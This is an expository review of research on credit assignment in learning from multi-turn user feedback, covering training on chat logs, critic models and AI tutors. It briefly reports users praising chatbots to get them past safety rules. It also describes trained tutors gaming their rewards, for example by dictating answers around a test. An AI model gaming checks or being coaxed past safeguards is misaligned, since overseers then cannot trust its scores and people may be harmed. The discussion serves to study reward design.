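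Reading the two requests together supports a different pair of comparisons. The last draft is better than the second, as before, and also better than the first. The comparison with the first draft requires only that p be below 8. The resulting range for p, from 0.5 to 8, is much wider but contains the true value.

Other systems store a rating for each reply instead of a comparison, and they risk the opposite mistake. If they treat "now cut it to a page" as a complaint, they penalize the five-page draft, even though the user had told the model to ignore length. The model then learns not to follow that instruction.

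Her wording contains the information that would prevent both errors. "Never mind the length" shows that she is setting a preference aside for the moment, and "now" marks the start of the next stage. A learner can use these clues only if it sees both messages. The model was right to carry out each request as it came, and the difficulty arises only when a learner infers her general preferences from the requests.

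### How often users give feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what people write back to chatbots without being asked for a rating. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS, where people mostly test and compare models, and 34 from WildChat, where people used GPT models free of charge in return for sharing their logs. After the removal of one faulty LMSYS conversation, the messages that contained feedback were as follows:

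| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. The LMSYS figures probably overstate how common feedback is, because those conversations came from an earlier study whose annotators had already found feedback in them. The WildChat sample was random but small. Conversations may also run long because the user is still dissatisfied.

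The feedback labels can't show how many of these messages were part of a plan. Negative feedback had four categories: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, and asking for something missing. A request to label the y-axis of a plot counts as negative feedback, though the user may have planned from the start to check the curve before labeling the axes.

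The logs do contain one kind of planned feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that many LMSYS prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model past its safety rules, and that users praised its replies to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. A system that stores such praise as approval of a good answer learns from a message that was meant to influence the model's next reply.

### Why training on the logs gave mixed results

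Liu, Zhang and Choi then tested whether negative feedback could improve a model. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new replies to replace ones that users had criticised. They gave it either the user's request alone or the request with the original reply and the criticism. For each of these two settings, they used 20,000 conversations to train two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new reply to the original request.

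Using the criticism improved results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions, but worsened them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Vicuna scored 6.09 on MT-Bench before training. After training on WildChat data, it scored 6.38 without the criticism and 6.86 with it. On WildBench, it scored 26.0 before training, 28.0 after training without the criticism, and 23.4 after training with it.

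A simpler method, which only encouraged replies that drew praise and discouraged those that drew criticism, also gave mixed results. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with data from either source.

The paper suggests that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. The training format could easily have this effect. In the bus briefing example, it would teach the model to respond to "put everything in, never mind the length" with the one-page version that answers "now cut it to a page".

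A separate test on LMSYS data fits this explanation. A reward model, which scores replies automatically, compared replies written with the criticism against replies written from the request alone. The replies that used the criticism won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the criticism, and 19% when it was not. They contained something the user had asked for later, which made them worse answers to the original request.

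Detection errors must also have contributed. On the fully labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages the automatic detector marked as feedback were feedback, and it found just 36% of those the annotators had marked. The study doesn't separate these causes, and nobody counted the staged requests. The authors acknowledge two simplifications that matter for such requests. They gave feedback the same importance wherever it came in a conversation, and they assumed it always concerned the latest reply.

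### Crediting a reply with the user's next message

Logs record conversations that have already happened. Researchers can also train a model while it talks to a simulated user, which lets them check whether each conversation ended well. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, combine that check with the user's reactions along the way. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), trains customer-service agents that use tools such as a booking database:

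1. The agent attempts the same task in several separate conversations. Each earns 1 if the database ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise.
2. The method subtracts the average reward of these conversations and divides by their standard deviation. The result is an advantage that applies to everything the agent did in that conversation.
3. With each message, the simulated user also produces a label that the agent never sees. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1. A vague or invalid message counts as 0. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing one's mind counts as −1.
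4. The label applies to the segment just before it, meaning everything the agent wrote and did since the user's previous message. The method compares it with the labels at the same point in the other conversations, again subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
5. The agent learns from the sum

   total advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage.

FACA raised the average success rate across nine test domains from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. The lower figure in each pair is for a model trained on the final outcome alone. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

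The gains came mainly from the two Telecom domains, where the larger model improved from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. Over the other seven domains, the average gain was about 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one. Zhao and colleagues explain that Telecom users carry out steps on their own devices and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the last instruction worked. In other domains, much of the progress happens inside tools that the user can't see.

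A single-run test with the smaller model checked whether the timing of reactions matters. Success averaged 39.4% with each reaction credited to the segment before it, 33.9% with reactions shifted by one segment, 32.7% with random reactions, and 34.7% with training on the outcome alone. In these tasks, then, a reaction mostly concerns what the agent has just done, and treating it that way is useful.

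A staged request would be an exception. Suppose eight conversations start from the same task, four succeed, and in one of the successful ones the user follows a long draft with "now cut it to a page". FACA would probably label this as a challenge or a change of mind, so −1, while the other seven conversations get +1 at that point. The reaction advantage of the long draft is then −2.65, and its total advantage is

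1 + 0.5 × (−2.65) = −0.32.

The agent would become less likely to write the long draft, even though the draft was a necessary step in a successful conversation. FACA bases its label only on the next reaction and never revises it after later ones. Zhao and colleagues call crediting the previous segment a working assumption and note that a change of mind may have nothing to do with the agent. They also keep the weight on reactions at or below 0.5 so that the outcome usually dominates.

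In FACA, the database determines what counts as success, so misreading a user's reaction can only assign credit to the wrong step. A reward learner that has to infer the user's objective from the same reactions can also get the objective wrong.

### Dividing up the result of a whole conversation

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ITPO, a method that does not use labels for individual reactions. It derives a reward for each of the model's replies from a reward for the whole conversation.

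The method trains a second language model to score each reply. For every word in a reply, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability this second model gives the word and the probability a fixed reference model gives it. Training adjusts the second model until the sum of these logarithms over all the replies predicts how well the conversation turned out. The sum over a single reply is that reply's score. Scores for single words fluctuated a great deal during training, but the ranking of whole replies settled quickly.

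The normalised version of ITPO turns the scores into shares of the final reward:

share of reply k = exp(score k / η) / sum of exp(score / η) over all replies.

If three replies score 2, 1 and 0 and η is 1, their shares of the reward are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the conversation's reward is 0.8, they receive about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. The shares become nearly equal when η is very large, while a very small η gives almost all of the reward to the highest-scoring reply.

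Wang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics help, document writing and medical advice, with another language model simulating the user. One version improved the combined score for quality and brevity by 34% on mathematics, 12% on documents and 8% on medical advice, compared with giving every reply the same reward based on the whole conversation. With a different training algorithm, the improvement on documents was only 1.6%.

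Three experts agreed on the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations. The normalised scores matched 48 of these 64 choices and the plain scores matched 47, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger model asked to judge the replies directly, matched 58.

ITPO would handle the bus briefing better than FACA does. It has no rule that turns "now cut it to a page" into a penalty, and the five-page draft can get a good share if conversations with such drafts tend to end well. But a reply's score depends only on the reply and the conversation up to that point. Two of the three training algorithms also credit each reply with only its own share, so a reply gets credit for preparing a later success only if the second model has learned to recognise the preparation.

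ITPO also treats the end of the conversation as the end of the work. The simulated user aims at a known target document, so the final score is reliable. But a real user might take the five-page draft away and cut it herself. The conversation would then end with a draft that she never meant to use as it stood.

### Rewarding a reply for what it leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate the later effects of a reply by simulating them. After each candidate reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation several times, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

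reward of a reply = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated future).

The function R combines task success, a penalty for the amount of text, and a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The simulation runs for only a few turns to limit computation.

In the bus example, suppose the user has just asked for everything, and the model can either write five pages or ignore her request and write six items on one page. Judged immediately, the five pages score −5 and the single page scores 3. But suppose that in 90% of simulated futures she then asks for the cut and ends with a score of 5, and in the other 10% she leaves with the five pages. The long draft is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. If she would accept the single page as it is, that reply is worth 3, so the long draft is better.

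This is close to far-sighted scoring, but it uses the likely future instead of the best one still reachable. The difference is useful if users often leave halfway, because a long draft is then risky.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on document editing, coding and mathematics. On average, their best versions did 18.5% better at the tasks than the best baseline, which was usually the same model prompted to ask more questions. On documents, they also compared rewards based on one, two or three future turns with rewards for the immediate reply alone. Including future turns gave better documents and shorter conversations, and including more of them generally helped more. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

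These results show that judging replies by their immediate effect leads to worse outcomes even when the objective is known. They don't show how to infer an objective from users' requests, because the simulated user receives the objective in advance. A reward learner would have to run the simulation for each candidate objective and determine which ones would lead a user to write these requests in this order.

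### Three ways to credit a critique

Language models increasingly write the criticism as well. A *critic* model comments on an answer, and an *actor* model revises it. If several rounds follow one another, the critic's training depends on how much credit each critique gets for the outcome. With the bus briefing's scores, three rules give very different answers:

| Rule | "Put everything in" | "Now cut it to a page" |
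|---|---|---|
| Change in the next revision | −7.5 | +10 |
| Change from first draft to final result | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| In hindsight, final result minus the likely result without this critique | +2 | +10 |

The first rule divides the total correctly, since −7.5 and +10 add up to the overall gain of 2.5. But a critic that learns from each number separately will stop making the first critique, which asks for everything, and the second will then have nothing worth cutting. If each critique also received credit for all later changes, the first would get 2.5. The second rule rewards both critiques, but it would reward a useless third one just as much. The hindsight figures add up to far more than 2.5 because much of each critique's value depends on the other.

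### Credit from the next revision

Most recent work that trains critics by reinforcement learning uses some form of the first rule. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a critic when the revised program passes its tests. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) samples several critiques of an answer and rewards those that lead to revisions a judge prefers, without judging the critiques themselves. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages so that it learns both to tell good answers from bad ones and to give helpful advice.

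*ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model that receives the criticism. It bases the reward on the change in correctness between the model's first answer and its answer after the critique, which distinguishes keeping a correct answer from fixing a wrong one.

Even with a single round, a better revision doesn't prove that the critique was good. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, point out that a capable actor (the model that revises the answer) may improve its answer without following the advice, while a weak one may fail to carry out good advice. When they replaced a critic with a larger one, the critiques looked better but the revisions improved little on average. A larger actor improved its answers much more with the same critiques.

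A judge therefore receives the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision, and assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether the criticized aspect improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this score outperformed a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training, as well as critics trained only on the quality of the revision or only on the quality of the critique.

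This judge might well approve of "put everything in", because the draft was incomplete, the model followed the request and completeness improved. But the score covers only one critique and revision, so it would be the same whether the advice was preparation for later cuts or only made the text longer.

### Credit from the final result

*REVES* (2026) trains models to revise their own answers. It looks through successful chains of answers for failed ones that were nearly right, and trains the model to correct each in a single step. It rejects two simple ways to handle a chain. One gives every turn the same advantage, based on the final result, even though some intermediate answers are much closer to correct than others. The other pools the answers from all the chains and treats each as an independent sample.

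It justifies this by describing each turn as a fresh attempt at the same problem rather than a step in a longer process. That description is reasonable for a maths problem with one correct answer, but it doesn't fit the bus briefing, where the last turn works only because the previous turn produced something to cut.

### Credit in hindsight

In *CriticSearch*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer questions that require several web searches. After each attempt, a separate model reads the full record together with the correct answer and marks each search as good or bad. The good searches split one unit of credit equally, so if there are three, each gets a third. This credit makes up a quarter of the training signal, and the correctness of the final answer makes up the rest.

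A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.3% exact answers across four sets of questions when trained without the judge and 38.4% when trained with it. It averaged 36.6% when the judge saw the full record but not the correct answer, so the record and the correct answer both seem to help. Training without the judge also broke down after about 400 steps, while training with it kept improving.

The researchers checked several ways of scoring searches against human labels on 20 attempts. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the labels about 80% of the time. The method that gave every search the final answer's score agreed with them least. They conclude that a larger judge trains a better model, but their figures support this only for the smaller of the two models they trained. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the larger judge lowered the average from 38.4% to about 37.7%, because of a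 sharp drop on one set of questions.

CriticSearch judges searches, so applying it to a chain of criticism is an extrapolation. It would help because a judge who sees the one-page briefing can recognise what the five-page draft was for. But a judge who knows that a conversation succeeded may also see a purpose in steps that had none.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that guards against this. The judge's only role is to select the part of the record that seems decisive. The method then restarts the task from there several times to measure how much that part contributed.

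### Loops of feedback and revision

Some recent methods do train models on several rounds of feedback. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses written feedback on maths problems that a model can't yet solve. The model tries each problem eight times. If every attempt fails, GPT-4o summarises what went wrong, and the model makes eight new attempts with this advice. If these fail too, the model gets new advice and a third and final round.

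The model learns only from the first round in which an attempt succeeds. If some attempts in that round are right and others wrong, it learns from the difference between them. If all eight are right, it learns from the difference between them and the previous round's failures. If every round fails, it learns nothing from that problem.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.3% across eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best competing method, which also used GPT-4o's critiques, averaged 42.8%, and ordinary training on right and wrong answers averaged 39.6%. On one set of competition problems, removing the feedback rounds reduced the score from 24% to 16%. Allowing more rounds helped at first and then made little difference.

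MulFeRL rarely penalizes temporary damage, because every wrong answer scores 0. It doesn't reward preparation either. If the first piece of advice leads to a promising wrong answer and the second turns it into a correct one, only the second round counts. The formula for the next attempt includes the problem and the newest advice, but not the earlier advice. In the bus example, the model would receive "now cut it to a page" without the request before it.

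Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, keep the whole history but give the model only a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer. They had noticed that models trained to answer in one turn seldom made use of such feedback. In about 70% of the cases where such a model failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

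They trained models with up to five attempts per problem. A correct answer earned less the later it came, and with their main setting the reward halved with each attempt. A second rule subtracted a penalty for repeated answers:

penalty = λ × (1 − number of different answers / number of attempts).

Success within five attempts rose by up to 14% compared with single-turn training. For one 3-billion-parameter model, it rose from 79.7% to 88.5% on the maths problems used for training. Training with ten attempts brought no significant further gain. Training with the "try again" messages improved the best result by more than 8% over the same training with blank messages.

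Conditional independence holds almost perfectly here, even though the model does better when it considers all the earlier feedback. Once the correct answer and the attempts are known, each "try again" follows automatically, and the earlier messages add no information about it. The history helps because the messages rule out different answers, which is how independent evidence accumulates. No teacher is planning ahead, so a learner can safely treat each message separately and add up what it learns.

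### A direct test of independence

None of these studies directly tests the independence assumption on chained critiques. The closest result comes from agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) assigns credit by updating a running belief after each turn, so a turn's credit depends on what came before it. Removing parts of the method showed that both this dependence on history and adding up the evidence over whole turns contributed to the improvement. But the method assigns credit to the actions of an agent that receives no criticism along the way.

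A direct test requires researchers to know what participants are trying to achieve. Researchers could give participants a description of a document, such as a one-page briefing that covers certain points, and let them make as many requests as they like to get a language model to produce it. Participants should choose whether to work in stages, because instructing them to do so would determine how often they do.

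The first step is to predict each request from the assigned objective and the current draft, then add the earlier requests as predictors. If conditional independence holds, adding them won't improve the predictions. Drafts that different people reached through different requests would be especially informative. For example, someone who has just said "never mind the length" should be more likely to ask for a cut than someone who received the same five pages unprompted.

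The second step is to hide the objective and have four learners infer it. Two would score each request by the draft it produces, and two by the best draft still reachable after it. Within each pair, one learner would use the earlier requests and the other would ignore them. All four need the same underlying model and conversations. The two learners that score by the best reachable draft will do equally well if only the scoring matters, but the one that uses earlier requests will do better if the links between requests matter too.

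For critiques written by models, researchers could also run each chain with the first critique removed, with the second removed, and with both removed. In the bus example, the final scores would be 5 with both requests, −5 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 2.5 with neither. The amount that depends on the combination is

5 − (−5) − 3 + 2.5 = 9.5.

This figure would be 0 if the effect of each critique didn't depend on the others. It doesn't measure whether the critiques are independent as evidence. Two critiques can reinforce each other even if the critic didn't plan it, so the experiment that removes critiques can't replace the one with people.

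## Tutors who hold back the answer

Tutors plan around what a student will be able to do later, much as a user who asks for a longer draft so that she can cut it later plans around a document. Either one's turns can look unhelpful when read one at a time.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) includes a conversation in which a learner has to write an equation for a rectangular dog yard. The owner has 500 feet of fencing, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The learner first answered x + 2y = 500. The tutor, a language model instructed to withhold the answer, asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the learner correctly gave 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate changes this, and the learner went back to x + 2y = 500. After one more question, the learner found the right equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Anyone who judged the question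 about the gate by the learner's next reply would call it a failure.

In the earlier sections, a machine could misread the feedback a person gave it. Here the feedback is a tutor's turn, addressed to a student who may understand it correctly. The misreading happens when somebody else scores the turn, for example to train a tutoring model, or infers the tutor's goal from it.

### Why withholding can be the right move

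Koedinger and Aleven (2007) called the tutor's problem of deciding how much to help the *assistance dilemma*. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that both too much and too little help can impair learning, and that the best amount depends on the learner's state. A student who gets the answer too early skips the work that would have taught her the method, and one who gets it too late may give up.

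In *productive failure*, students struggle with a problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. Kapur (2008) found that these students can understand the concept more deeply. According to *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026), this works only if a consolidation phase follows, in which the teacher builds on the students' attempts or contrasts them with other cases.

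A teacher who sets such a problem can be giving instrumentally bad feedback in the strict sense. If the lesson ended with the failed attempts, the students might be worse off than before, because unresolved confusion can turn into frustration or boredom. Withholding an answer usually doesn't leave a learner worse off than before. If she stops after the question about the gate, she still has the wrong equation she arrived with, and she is worse off only compared with being told the answer. But people who score tutors compare withholding the answer with giving it, so they can misread this plan just as easily.

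Suppose the tutor can either tell the learner the equation or ask about the gate, with these invented chances of success:

| Measure of success | Tell her the equation | Ask about the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Her next reply is correct | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| She solves the same problem at the end, with the conversation in front of her | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| She solves a new problem without the tutor's words | 0.30 | 0.70 |

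An observer who sees the tutor ask about the gate might wonder whether the tutor cares about the student. A tutor who doesn't care picks each option with probability 0.5. An observer who uses the choice rule with β = 5 and scores each option by the next reply expects a caring tutor to ask about the gate with probability 1/(1 + e^3.25), or 0.04. Starting from even odds, this observer becomes 93% sure that the tutor doesn't care. An observer who uses the same rule and starting odds but measures the result later, on the new problem, expects a caring tutor to ask about the gate with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88, and becomes 64% sure that the tutor does care.

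Developers who train tutoring models have to make the same choice. Three recent methods measure at progressively later points, roughly in the order of the table's rows.

### Scoring a turn by the student's next reply

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, use preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of candidate replies to make the better one more likely. For each point in a tutoring dialogue, they collect candidate turns from human tutors and several language models. A student model predicts the probability that the student's next reply will be correct. GPT-4o then rates the candidate from 1 to 10 for good teaching, and the two results combine into

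score = λ × probability of a correct reply + (1 − λ) × rating,

with the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and λ normally set to 0.5. Two candidates become a training pair if their scores differ by more than 0.1.

In one dialogue, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student forgets to subtract what she paid. The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries had cost her something and told the student to try again. The student model gave this turn a 0.33 chance of producing a correct reply, and GPT-4o rated it 4. GPT-4o's turn worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, which had a 0.59 chance and was rated 10. The trained tutor asked how much $50 divided by 2 is, which had a 0.84 chance and was also rated 10. Under the formula, the last two turns score 0.80 and 0.92, a large enough difference to form a training pair.

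Across the test dialogues, the predicted chance of a correct reply averaged 0.65 for the trained tutor, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. According to Scarlatos and colleagues, the trained tutor scores higher mainly because it sets concrete tasks that the student can manage. Breaking a problem into smaller steps is often good teaching, but the prediction rises in the same way when a question is merely easy. It also leaves out the benefit of a hard question that helps the student two turns later.

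Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, describe this kind of training as focused only on short-term helpfulness. That is a little unfair, since GPT-4o's rating depends partly on whether the tutor withholds the final answer. But nearly all the candidates withheld it, including 97% of the human turns, so this criterion rarely separates a good turn from a bad one. The short-term part of the score is the prediction of the next reply, which resembles customer-service training that credits each message with the user's next reaction.

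No students took part in the study. Two volunteers compared turns from ten dialogues and preferred the trained tutor to both GPT-4o and the human tutors, but their rankings of which turn would lead to a correct reply barely correlated (0.06). Scarlatos and colleagues propose that later work train for longer-term results, such as a test after the dialogue.

### Scoring the whole conversation

TutorRL, which Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, introduced, waits until the conversation is over. A tutor with 7 billion parameters talks to a simulated student, another language model, for up to 16 turns about a maths problem. The student then tries the problem several times with the conversation still in view. Separate judge models read the conversation and either accept or reject the teaching. The reward is

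reward = share of correct final attempts − λ if any judge rejects the conversation.

This one result determines the credit for every tutor turn, so the question about the gate would get the same credit as the later question that led to the right equation. This removes the penalty for a wrong reply along the way.

The reward creates a different difficulty, because a student who sees the answer will usually get the problem right. With the chances in the table, telling earns 0.95 − λ if the judges object and asking about the gate earns 0.80, so telling is the better policy unless λ is above 0.15. The right value of λ depends on how well guidance works for a given student and problem, so developers have to tune it.

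The published results show how much it matters. "Gain" here is the rise in the student's success rate on the tutored problem, in percentage points:

| Penalty λ | Gain | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer away, and by this measure it was the most successful of the six. The values in between don't follow a smooth curve, which makes tuning harder. In another version, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the reward for correct attempts and kept only the judges. That tutor gave the solution away in 3.4% of conversations, but the student gained only 7.6 points, which suggests that it is easier to train a tutor to hold back than to train it to hold back in a way that helps.

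### Testing on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues argue that the test itself should change. In their method, called EDUARDO, the student has to solve a problem the tutor never discussed, and the tutor's words are no longer there to copy. For example, if the conversation was about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might use 34,034. The method calculates the reward as follows:

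1. Before any tutoring, the simulated student tries the new problem 16 times. The share of correct attempts is the starting level.
2. The tutor and the student talk about the original problem for up to 22 turns. Nobody gives the tutor the solution, so it has to work it out itself.
3. The method replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "hidden" and leaves the student's own messages as they were.
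4. The student tries the new problem another 16 times, with only this censored conversation to look at.
5. If the student has improved, the gain is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

   gain = (level after − level before) / (1 − level before).

If the difference is zero or negative, it is used unchanged as the gain. A positive gain shrinks if the tutor exceeds the limits of 150 visible tokens per turn (a token is a word or part of one) and 512 tokens of private reasoning. A judge model checks whether everything the tutor said was correct and whether the tutor avoided handing over the solution. If the conversation fails either check, the reward is −0.2, whatever the student learned.

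Suppose the student solves the new problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and in 10 of 16 afterwards. The level rises from 0.25 to 0.625, so the gain is 0.375/0.75, or 0.5. The reward is 0.5 if the tutor stayed within its budgets and passed both checks, and −0.2 if it handed over the solution.

Macina and colleagues call the two checks *gates*. A tutor that fails either one gets no credit for the student's success. TutorRL instead subtracts its penalty from the student's success, so a tutor that gives away the answer can still score well if that success is large enough.

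With the tutor's words hidden, the conversation can help the student only through what she wrote herself. Given the chances in the invented table and a starting level of 0.20, telling would produce a gain of 0.10/0.80, or 0.13, and asking about the gate would produce 0.50/0.80, or 0.63. If simulated students behaved like this, the test alone would be enough to train the tutor to hold back, and the gate against handing over the solution would be unnecessary.

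### A learning gain that cannot tell teaching from telling

The simulated student did not behave like this. Macina and colleagues trained the smallest of their four tutors, with 4 billion parameters, once with the full method and three more times with one part missing:

| Version | Gain on the new problem | Conversations that handed over the solution | Preferred to a human teacher's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
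| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The last column comes from an independent scoring model, which compared each tutor's turns with those of human teachers at the same points in 500 recorded dialogues. The 13% in the third row is unreliable because that tutor often used up its output limit on private reasoning, so it sent the student an empty message.

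The gains differed by at most 0.03, and each has a margin of error of about 0.04. Yet removing the gates doubled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution. Macina and colleagues explain that the simulated student improved by about 0.24 whether it worked out the answer or copied it. Giving away the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't remove the behavior.

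Hiding the tutor's words also leaves a way around the test. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked her to repeat it, so it was still visible in her messages. The correctness gate now also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should write.

A tutor that teaches and one that gives away the answers can produce nearly the same test score, so the score alone is almost no evidence of which kind of tutor produced it. This makes it risky to infer a tutor's aims from outcomes. The gates work because somebody decided in advance that handing over the solution is wrong.

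Studies also differ in how often they find that a tutor gives away the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the untrained model behind TutorRL gave away the solution in 29% of conversations. Macina and colleagues found a rate of 93% for the same model and 83% for the trained TutorRL. The set-ups differed in several ways, but a stricter definition of giving away the solution probably explains much of the gap. EDUARDO's training judge also flags a tutor for naming the key method before the student has tried anything, even in a question. The 31% and 61% are therefore comparable with each other, but not with the results for TutorRL.

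Macina and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has a narrow basis. They trained each version once, at a single model size, and tested one saved copy of it. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training, so the gates had less to correct there.

### The move that disappeared

No part of the reward names a teaching technique, so a change in the tutor's habits reveals which techniques the reward favours. Macina and colleagues sorted the turns of the 27-billion-parameter tutor into 13 kinds of move, before and after training, in 100 situations taken from real tutoring sessions:

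| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The first two moves became rare because they risk failing the gate. Asking for a justification also makes the student look slower for a moment, since she has to defend an answer that may already be correct. But it gets her to write down reasoning that will still be visible in the test, and the share of these requests more than doubled. A tutor trained only on the next reply would have had little reason to learn to ask for justifications.

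Another move, asking the student to work independently, fell to 0.0%. Human tutors do this as part of *fading*, gradually withdrawing support as the student becomes more capable. Macina and colleagues attribute the loss to the length of the episode they score. Fading helps over several problems, but each conversation covers only one and the test follows immediately, so the benefit comes too late to affect the score.

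In an invented example, one tutor guides a student through every problem, and she gains 0.30 each time. Another tutor leaves her to work alone on the first problem, where she gains only 0.20, but she becomes more independent and gains 0.35 on each of the next four. Over five problems, she gains 1.50 with the first tutor and 1.60 with the second. Training that scores one problem at a time removes the second tutor's better strategy because it yields 0.20 instead of 0.30 on the first problem.

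Scoring all five problems together would bring back letting the student work alone, but only on the earlier problems. On the fifth, it would again lower the score by 0.10 and leave no time for a benefit, so training would remove it there. Scoring a longer episode moves the cutoff later, but any move whose benefit comes after the cutoff still looks like a mistake. TutorRL moved the cutoff from the next reply to the end of the conversation, and EDUARDO extended it to one further problem. A teacher preparing a student for an exam in June, or for a job, plans beyond all of these cutoffs.

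The explanation is plausible. Training a tutor on several problems in a row would test it, but Macina and colleagues did not do this, and their simulated student would make it difficult. The student is a *frozen* language model, whose internal settings never change, so whatever it learns exists only in the text of the current conversation and is lost when the conversation ends. To reward fading, researchers would have to pass the student's notes from one problem to the next, or use a student that can retain what it has learned.

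The same limitation affects anyone who watches human tutors and infers what they want. If the recordings end with the session, a tutor who says "try the next one by yourself" appears to be withdrawing help for no reason. But human tutors aren't always following a clever plan. In the sessions behind the 13 moves, tutors told the answer or solved the problem with the student in about 29% of their moves, and some of the tutors recorded for the strawberry problem and similar ones lost patience.

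### Judging the conversation without testing the student

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to score the whole conversation, without testing the student. The judge scores eight dimensions: accuracy, avoiding giving the answer away, completeness, managing how much the student has to take in at once, Socratic guidance, encouraging students to reflect on their own thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. A conversation that breaks off before the tutoring is complete gets zero on all eight.

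This design can credit a move whose benefit comes after the conversation ends, provided that an expert has already listed it as good teaching. Each dimension reflects the expert's judgment of what helps students in the long run. If the judge's criteria included well-timed independent work, training could preserve it. But the score depends on the expert being right, and a tutor can learn to satisfy the judge without teaching students anything.

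PEARL penalizes long conversations, which can discourage a tutor from being patient. Without the penalty, the trained tutor's conversations averaged 15 rounds, so Chang and colleagues reduce the score of any conversation that takes more turns than the shortest complete one in the same group. To keep the penalty mild, the method first rounds each score to one of five levels, and length can never push a conversation down to the level below.

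However, the method then divides the differences within a group by their spread. If all the conversations in a group reach the same level, they differ only in length, and this step turns a tiny difference into a full-sized incentive to be brief. With the penalty, conversations averaged 6.9 rounds. Their overall score from PEARL's own judge was slightly higher (92.9 against 92.1), but their scores fell from 93.3 to 88.6 for Socratic guidance and from 93.9 to 90.7 for adapting to the student. EDUARDO's limit on words per turn doesn't directly discourage extra turns, although its conversations have a fixed maximum.

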